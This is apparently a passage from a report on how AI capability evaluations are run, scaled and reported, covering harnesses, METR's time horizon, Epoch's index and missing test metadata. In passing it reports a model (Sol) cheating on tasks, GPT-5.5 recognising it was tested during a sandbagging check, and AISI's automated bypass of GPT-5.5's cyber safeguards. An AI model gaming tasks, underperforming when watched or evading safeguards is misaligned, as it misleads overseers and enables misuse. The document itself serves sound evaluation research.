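According to The Decoder, ARC Prize prefers a plain harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build a system around it. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the success on the first game evidently came from the builders' knowledge of it. This is a good argument against a harness built for one task, but a weaker one against compaction, which contains no knowledge of any particular game.

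Fixed conditions also let assessors compare models released years apart, if they rerun the older models whenever the conditions change. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AISI's Inspect, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept its cyber tests capped at 2.5 million tokens so that results stayed comparable, and acknowledged that the cap limited the models' success. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

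Using the same harness for every model may still disadvantage some of them. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes this reasoning may handicap them more than a model trained to rely on written notes. The comparison would then partly measure how well each model's training fits the harness. OpenAI proposes that people comparing models use the settings in its own products. That could be fair to competitors only if assessors also used the settings that suit competitors' models.

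Some assessors will adapt the test conditions better than others. One team might spend three weeks on prompts and tools and raise a model's score from 50% to 70%, while another has two days and reaches 55%. The 15-point gap reflects the teams' time and skill, but a reader who sees only the final scores could mistake it for a disagreement about the model.

METR's usual procedure combines the two approaches. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR staff choose a harness for each model on a small development set and fix any spurious failures there. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate test set and check whether it had enough tokens. The tasks and scoring stay the same for all models, but the harness can differ. Good results still depend partly on METR's skill, though METR cannot tune the harness on the tasks that produce the final estimate.

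### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, bases the choice of test conditions on what the assessor wants to claim. It distinguishes three kinds of claim and lists the evidence a report on each should contain.

| Claim | Appropriate conditions | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain type of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The set-up, elicitation method, effort, tokens, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible proxy for the claimed capability |
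| One model outperforms another | Fixed tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance | All these conditions, the cost or token efficiency, and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand a certain type of attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary | The behaviour or attack tested, the safeguards in place, the attack method and harness, and the budget |

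The playbook's example of a safeguard test is UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5. Expert testers found a way round the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically and continued when the safeguards blocked a request. A test with ordinary prompts would have shown only that the safeguards resist unsophisticated users.

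For capability claims, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success when a user can try repeatedly. If each attempt costs $20 and has an independent 5% chance of success, a success costs $400 on average. An attacker might consider that cheap, even though a 5% success rate looks low on a benchmark.

For all three, the assessor should explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, broken tasks, answers that had leaked into training data and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested for deliberate underperformance by leading GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might cause its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. This is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because in 52% of these samples the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being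 tested, compared with none in the control condition.

OpenAI has an interest in these rules. It asks assessors of its models' capabilities to use Codex as a "common floor", which means running at least a baseline in it. This request is reasonable, because many people will use the models through Codex and tests in a stripped-down harness could miss a dangerous capability. It may even be against OpenAI's commercial interest, since evidence of such a capability can delay a release. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. This suggestion is more questionable, because OpenAI develops its models and Codex together, which could put competitors' models at a disadvantage. An assessor could check this by repeating part of the comparison in a competitor's harness and seeing whether the ranking changes.

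### The Network's rule and the NIST draft

The best-practice document that the International Network completed in July 2026 similarly recommends scoring every model the same way, while letting the standardisation of prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the evaluation. The results for Sol show a problem with uniform scoring. If METR counts all cheating as failure for every model, a model that cheats often will lose more credit than an equally capable model that seldom cheats, so the ranking will partly reflect how often each model cheats. Uniform scoring prevents an assessor from favouring one model through the scoring, but the report also needs to give each model's rate of cheating.

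The Network also wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. Evaluators should first explore the model's behaviour on two to five questions that they do not use for tuning or the final score.

The Network advises evaluators to tune on one part of a benchmark and report results on another, which makes the reported result less precise. If a benchmark has 100 questions and the evaluator keeps 25 for the final score, a result of 50% has a standard error of 10 points, compared with 5 points for the full set. The Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, but calls this a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share. A small benchmark may not have enough questions both to tune the test well and to measure the result precisely.

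The Network took several principles from NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a voluntary guide by the US centre. According to the Network, these are that a test should allow meaningful comparisons, resemble real use as far as practical, and keep costs under control. These principles can conflict. Testing each model with its developer's own tools may resemble real use more closely but make the models harder to compare, and larger token budgets cost more. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort someone makes to improve it, which NIST calls "performance optimisation".

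NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and the version the Network cited in July was still the initial public draft. The Network's document does not cover tests of agents and refers readers instead to AI 800-2, METR's protocol and other guides. UK AISI reports that the members intend to give agents particular attention in their next guidance. Neither document therefore gives auditors a settled standard for testing agents, where harness and budget matter most.

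### Reporting both results

An assessor can compromise by publishing one result under fixed conditions and another from its best effort. ARC Prize adopted a version of this after testing Astra. It now reports Standard and Provider Adapter results separately and labels each one.

The labels did not prevent a misleading comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 99.9% figure and said Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

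Readers cannot correct such a comparison with a standard conversion. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, whereas Astra's best score on the private ones rose by about 60%. The games were different and Astra had little room to improve, but there is no reason to expect every model to gain by the same factor. A fair best-effort comparison needs at least two models tested on the same games in the second harness.

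Reporting two results works better for token budgets. An assessor can run every model once with a high limit and record how many tokens it had used when it solved each task. The same runs then show the share of tasks solved within 2.5 million tokens, 10 million or any other amount up to the limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve of tasks solved against tokens used and comparing models at matched budgets. The high limit makes the initial runs more expensive, but a later assessor with a budget of only 10 million tokens could still compare results at 10 million. This works only if the other conditions match and the model does not change its behaviour because it knows how many tokens it has left.

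METR's several figures for Sol are more informative than the 11.3-hour figure alone because they show how much the result depends on how cheating is scored. However, they do not give a decision-maker a usable estimate. Where Sol cheated, no scoring rule can show how it would have done in an honest attempt, so the remedy in this case is to repair the tasks and run them again.

A best-effort result should be reported as a lower bound on what the model can do if performance is still rising when the assessor runs out of time or money. Two assessors may reach different lower bounds without contradicting each other, and the higher one is the better guide to the model's potential if its successes are genuine. To compare their measurements, the assessors also need results from the same fixed conditions, including harness version, budget and treatment of cheating.

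## Statistical scales that link different tests

Even when two assessors use the same harness, budget and scoring rule, their scores aren't directly comparable if one set of tasks is harder than the other. Examiners have the same problem when students take different exams. Item response theory, one of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson compare, is one solution. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, two widely quoted measures of AI progress, are adaptations of it.

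### Ability, difficulty and anchors

In its simplest useful form, the theory gives the chance of success as

Pr(success) = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the task, α the slope and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the equation Jo and Wilson use, rearranged so that ability and difficulty share a scale. A model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope governs how quickly the chance changes on either side of that point. To get from a score p back to an ability, an assessor inverts the formula:

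C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α.

The term ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of success.

Suppose all tasks within a set are equally difficult and the slope is 1 throughout. Model X scores 73% on set A, which has difficulty 0, so its ability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. Model Y scores 50% on set B, which has difficulty 1.5, so its ability is 1.5. Y is the stronger model despite its lower score. The table adds a third model, Z, that was tested on both sets.

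| Model | Set A | Set B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | Not tested (38% expected) | 1.0 |
| Y | Not tested (82% expected) | 50% | 1.5 |
| Z | 50% | 18% | 0 |

Z is the anchor that links the two sets. Its log-odds are 0 on set A and −1.5 on set B, so B must be harder by 1.5. Without Z, nobody could know that B's difficulty is 1.5, because any other value would fit Y's score equally well. If the difficulty were 0.5, for example, Y's ability would also be 0.5, the formula would still predict a score of 50%, and X would be the stronger model. Seismologists used the nuclear explosion of known yield at Semipalatinsk as an anchor in the same way.

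One anchor is enough only if the assessor already knows the slopes. Suppose a fourth model, W, scores 73% on A. If B's slope is 1, W should score about 38% on B. If it scores 50% instead, B must have a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1.0 to fit both anchors, and Y is only level with X.

Linking also adds error. With n tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). If each set has 100 tasks and Z is the only anchor, the gap between X and Y has a standard error of about 0.45, because it combines the errors in all four scores. The gap is 0.5, so the new ranking is far from certain. If X and Y had both taken set A, the standard error would have been about 0.34.

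A test measures ability precisely only near its own difficulty. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that psychometricians plot this property as an "item information curve". For a model that scores 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2 logits. For one that scores 98%, it is about 0.7, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about 13 times as many tasks. A benchmark that nearly every model solves is therefore a poor link to other tests.

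### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects benchmark results and combines them into a single index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]).

Here C(m) is the capability of model m, and D(b) and α(b) are the difficulty and slope of benchmark b. This is the equation above with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because developers often publish only an average score. A drawback is that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would roughly double its weight.

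Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with three or fewer scores. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score, and the models scored on several benchmarks serve as the anchors. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores.

Even with plenty of anchors, the scale's zero and unit remain arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They call WinoGrande an anchor too, although it serves only this purpose and does not link the other benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability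 of 1.60 and GPT-5 had one of 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year.

The checks were fairly extensive:

- They refitted the model 100 times with a random selection of benchmarks missing. The median growth rate was 0.54 a year, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.
- Fixing the zero and unit with another benchmark changed the estimates only slightly, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.
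- Capabilities came out 0.12 higher on benchmarks that developers report than on benchmarks they do not. That is between two and three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.
- Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

The first two results are good evidence that the scale does not depend heavily on the analysts' choices, but weaker evidence that it measures general ability. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and removing a random tenth or half of the benchmarks would not correct such a lean.

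Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no error bars, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points on the scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

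Epoch AI's *Overview* says that the index uses 41 benchmarks. It also discloses that Google DeepMind funded the original paper and that some DeepMind researchers were co-authors. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so a competitor who suspected favouritism could rerun it.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The uncertainty intervals around models' scores are narrow compared with that trend, but wide compared with the gaps between rivals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. OpenAI's o3, released two weeks later, scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. o3 is probably the more capable model on this measure, but the intervals overlap, so the order is not certain.

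### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people with suitable expertise as they attempt it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time they needed predicted a model's success well. This let METR combine three sets of tasks that no single model could usefully link. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one set consists of 66 small steps in software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, while the problems in another, RE-Bench, take an expert eight hours. The third, HCAST, contains software tasks of varying length.

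For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write it is

Pr(success) = σ(β × log₂(h/t)),

where t is the human time for the task, β the slope and h the time horizon at 50% success. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Its chance on an eight-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, is σ(−1.2), or 23%. On a half-hour task it is 77%. Its horizon at 80% success is only 24 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of about 46 minutes, so the two horizons can give different impressions of which model is more dependable.

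The estimates become very uncertain near the top of the range. Suppose, for simplicity, that the estimate depends only on ten of the longest tasks, which take 16 hours each. With a slope of 0.6, eight successes imply a horizon of 79 hours and nine imply about 200. Ten successes set no upper limit. METR's actual fit also uses shorter tasks, but these add little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

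METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 to extend the range. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which serve as anchors between the two versions. Their horizons changed "somewhat" through the combined effect of new tasks and new testing software.

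METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated", and METR later warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Performance on work that needs judgement may not follow the same curve as coding, and a single horizon for both could hide the difference.

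### How good is the human clock?

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. Difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady improvement in ability would look like a sudden acceleration on METR's chart while the leading models' horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range.

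The human times are uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact, or uses an estimate if nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through to the final figures, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a published horizon of 10 hours could mean about 4 to 23 hours. The source is a pseudonymous blog post whose code was written largely by AI but is public.

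The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with task length can distort the doubling time. Suppose METR recruited its strongest people for its hardest tasks, and average experts would have taken twice as long on those tasks but the same time on the easy ones. The recent horizons would then be too short, the early ones would be correct, and real progress would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

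Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the people who supplied the times were a small, unrepresentative group and that the tasks are artificial. METR acknowledges much of the criticism about the tasks. A computer can score all its original tasks, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalise a mistake heavily.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds evidence from inside OpenAI and Google that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. This evidence is a strong reason not to interpret a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work, but a weaker objection to comparing models by their horizons on METR's own tasks, where all of them face the same artificial conditions.

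### One number for uneven abilities

Both scales assume that a single number can represent a model's ability, but Ho and colleagues' results include exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness".

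Ho and colleagues reply that the single number still predicts most scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. That is adequate for tracking the frontier over several years, but less useful to a regulator who wants to know about one dangerous skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index value and still be very capable in its own field.

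Epoch addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives every model four ability scores, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, and a single order of difficulty cannot represent this. Estimating more abilities requires more data, however. Epoch calculates a model's index for a field only if the model has results on at least two benchmarks in that field, and some models do not.

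Measuring the size of the gaps is a separate problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch's index and METR's time horizon are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. The index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially, and the data cannot show which is the true shape of progress. An analyst could replace every ability C with eᶜ, adjust the formula to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The order of the models would stay the same, but whether AI improved "twice as much" this year as last would depend on the choice of scale.

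### Errors that pass through the links

Leaked questions distort a linked scale more than a single test. Suppose Z, the anchor in the earlier example, had been trained on set A's questions and scored 73% on them instead of 50%. Its ability would appear to be 1.0. Its score on set B would still be 18%, so B would appear harder than A by 2.5 instead of 1.5. Y's estimated ability would then rise from 1.5 to 2.5, even though Y was never trained on the leaked questions. Using many anchors reduces this error and may also reveal which anchor was affected, because its scores fit the scale badly. Neither safeguard works well if most of the anchors were trained on the same questions.

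Saturation is easier to deal with, because models that score in the middle range on both old and new benchmarks can link them on one scale. Ho and colleagues designed their method for this purpose. But errors build up with each link. If four links each have an independent standard error of 0.3, their combined standard error is 0.6. The scale is usually least reliable for the newest benchmarks, since few models do well on a very hard benchmark when it first appears. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks for that reason.

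Differences in how assessors ran the tests also affect the scale. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions but takes other scores from outside sources, which often use different harnesses. For some models with results under several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest score. GPT-6 Astra's scores in its two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, both at maximum effort, differ by 3.7 in log-odds. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, that difference would shift the index by about 18 points if it were the only score, or more than a year of progress at the frontier. Including other benchmarks would reduce the shift, but statistical methods cannot determine which harness was the right one. Developers may also publish only flattering results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own runs and independent leaderboards.

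Two indices with the same name and formula can have different scales. Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added many internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal data with the public data, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version in November 2026 and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio of growth rates is safer to quote than an index value because it does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit. It still depends on which benchmarks Anthropic included, and outsiders would need scores for the internal benchmarks to check this effect.

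Epoch's own values can also change, even for models that nobody has retested, because every update refits all the data together. Anyone who quotes an index value needs to give the date of the edition.

### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls, so governments want to know how soon such models will match the leading closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also matters for national competition. Assessors usually express the gap in months, which is easy to understand but hides several choices made in estimating it.

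CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. It estimated the abilities of 35 models from results on 16 benchmarks in five domains, using a method based on item response theory. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. A 400-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by nine, which would raise a 50% chance to 90%.

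The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at cybersecurity. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. An earlier AISI publication gave a third range, based on other organisations' data.

| Source | Comparison | Domain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | Five domains combined | About 8 months |
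| AISI, latest estimate | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Leading open and closed models | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Open and closed models | External data | 4–8 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an anchor between the first two rows because both institutes tested it. The choice of open model therefore cannot be the main reason that one found a lag of 8 months and the other at most 7. The difference in domain is a more likely explanation, because a model can be closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in other fields. The institutes also calculated the lag differently. CAISI compared overall ability with a trend, whereas AISI looked for earlier closed models with similar results. These estimates are so rough that the difference between 7 and 8 months may not be meaningful.

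CAISI could separate the effects of domain and method by calculating a lag for cybersecurity alone. It has the right kind of data, since its assessment of GLM-5.2 reports overall and cyber capabilities in separate sections. If the cyber lag were also about 8 months, the method or the test conditions would be the more likely cause.

Even within one domain, the estimated lag depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose that over the past year the best closed models went from 60% to 90% on easy cyber tasks and from 10% to 40% on hard ones, at a steady pace. An open model that now scores 80% on the easy tasks and 15% on the hard ones is 4 months behind on the first and 10 months on the second. The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits this pattern. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks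 and failed at the hardest levels of exploit development, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This result does not contradict AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, which came from other models and a different mix of tasks.

An assessor can also calculate the lag from Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, an open model 7 points below the frontier is six months behind, and an error of 2 points would change that lag by almost two months. Epoch also cautions that open-weight developers seem to tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, its index understates the gap, and an assessor using private tasks should find a longer lag than one using public tasks, even with the same formula.

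Timing can matter as much as any of these choices. Suppose open developers release a model every six months, and each one matches the closed models of four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day but approaches ten just before the next release. AISI's latest comparison avoids this drift by counting back from the open model's release date. Comparing the best open and closed models available today instead gives a figure that depends on the day of the test.

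## Surveys of published benchmark results and a common record format

Anyone who combines scores from many sources, as Epoch does for its index, can allow for differences in test conditions only if somebody recorded them. Meta's LLaMA 65B model, for example, has reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The testers had used different evaluation software, but readers learned this only from a later blog post. Two linked projects have since collected published results on a large scale and counted how often such details of testing are missing.

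### Two counts of missing facts

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of more than 200,000 results that volunteers had contributed by 4 May 2026. The results cover 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and came in 31 formats. For each format, the team calculated how often the results included a given fact, then averaged these rates across the formats.

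| Fact | Average share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the test data | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the stated uncertainty | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

The average depends on the weighting. If every result counts equally, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of results, but this figure mostly describes one source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, which supplied 71% of them. The number of models is also too high because some names are duplicated. For example, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" are separate entries among the 25 most-tested models, with about 600 results each.

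In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) took results from this collection, merged variant names and added benchmark descriptions that software had extracted from papers and dataset pages. On 4 June their version had 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. To decide what a report should contain, two reviewers coded 730 recommendations from 52 papers, with high agreement, and the team interviewed about a dozen practitioners.

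Software then checked each record for missing facts and flagged a result as impossible to reproduce independently if it lacked the temperature or token limit. Results for agents also had to include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The software flagged 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

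Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 181 cases several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range.

### What an empty field can prove

An empty field shows that readers of the collection cannot see the information, but the developer may still have published it. A volunteer may have copied the score from a leaderboard and missed the settings in a long system card. The developers' 0.0% is therefore weak evidence about what developers publish, though good evidence that the information does not accompany their scores. Some reasoning models do not let users set a temperature, so an empty field may also mean that there was nothing to report.

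The share of results that others cannot reproduce could be higher than 96.5%. A record with both settings passes the check for ordinary tests even if it omits the prompt, and nobody can repeat the test exactly without the prompt.

Reuel and colleagues also scored each benchmark's documentation against 28 fields. The median was 10.7%, or three fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically extracted description. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions, and the original papers may have documented the benchmarks well.

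Errors in name matching affect the comparisons between sources. In a manual check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software had matched 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Merging two different benchmarks can create a false disagreement, and treating one benchmark as two can hide the fact that a second source reported on it. One of the reported disagreements is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Differences above the 5% threshold can also arise by chance, since two extra correct answers on a 30-question test are enough to exceed it.

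The two studies share data and several authors, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither collection is a random sample of published results. Together they give strong evidence that most scores circulate without their test conditions, but they cannot show how many of those scores are wrong.

### Developers' tables

System cards often list a new model's scores next to those of rival models, which encourages readers to compare them. However, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, have come from tests run under different conditions.

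| Model | Tasks | Trials averaged | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Apparently without extended reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | With reasoning |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 | 4 | OpenAI kept the 477-task subset for later models |
| Google's Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool and submit tool |

The missing tasks are a more serious difference than the number of trials, which affects the precision of an average but not its expected value. Leaving out tasks can shift the score itself. A model that solves 382 of 477 tasks scores 80.1%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81.0%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve. That range is wide enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

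Anthropic has also switched between 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. If single trials vary with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the standard error is 0.7 points for an average of 5 trials and 0.5 for an average of 10. This change should be disclosed but would rarely mislead anyone.

OpenAI made a more important change on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where it reported majority votes over 64 samples for o1 and over 8 for o3. In a majority vote, the model answers each question many times and its most common answer is scored. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, with ties broken at random. Its expected score on that question is 60% for a single answer, 71% for a vote of 8 and about 95% for a vote of 64. If the wrong answer is more common, a larger vote lowers the expected score. Majority-vote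 scores are therefore comparable only if the number of votes is the same.

Test conditions may differ between results in the same table, even when the table has a clear note. *Section 6*, a third-party copy of results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a standard configuration of five trials at maximum effort. It lists scores on SWE-bench Verified of 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. A different number of trials is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap, so the improvement is probably real, but other differences in set-up could affect its size.

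Published scores and benchmark names can also change after someone has copied them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections, including a change from "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowers a score on BrowseComp, a web-search test, from 74.72% to 74.01%. Better cheating detection had found nine more unintended solutions, which Anthropic marked as wrong without rerunning the test. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so scores for the others may still include such solutions.

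### The Every Eval Ever record

Batzner and colleagues propose a standard record that keeps a score together with the conditions under which it was obtained. Reuel and colleagues give an example in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2 Thinking scores 0.843 on GPQA Diamond, answering 167 of the 198 questions correctly.

The source block names the organisation that supplied the result, in this case the company Writer, and its relationship to the developer. It also states whether the contributor produced the result or copied it from a document. Separate entries give the evaluation software and its version, the date of the test and the date of the record. The record needs both dates so that readers don't mistake a 2024 result that a volunteer enters in 2026 for a new test.

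The model block identifies the model and how the assessor accessed it. It names the platform if the model was hosted, or the software that ran the model if it was on the assessor's own computers.

Generation settings include temperature, token limit, number of samples and the sequences that make the model stop writing. For agents, the record can also include tools, sandbox settings and limits on the run. Contributors leave unknown settings blank rather than assuming a default.

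The metric block gives the score's type, range and direction. Without the direction, a reader cannot tell whether 0.31 is good, as it might be for toxicity, or poor, as it might be for coding. Even a familiar name can hide a difference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(total loss / N),

where N may be the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues give 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for the same model, Llama-2-7B, with the same total loss. With both counts, a reader could convert one figure into the other exactly. Without them, the second figure looks like a much worse result.

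The last part is an optional file of item-level results. Each line holds one question or task with the model's output, the reference answer and the score. For agents, the line can hold the whole exchange, including tool calls. A code computed from the question and its reference answer lets users find the same item in another assessor's file.

### What averages cannot show

Recalculating Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified score on the 477 tasks that OpenAI uses requires the result for each task, not just the average.

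Item-level results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a gap of 3 points. From the totals alone, an analyst who treats the two results as independent gets a standard error of 2.6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But suppose the item-level results show that A solved 25 tasks that B failed, while B solved only 10 that A failed. The standard error is then

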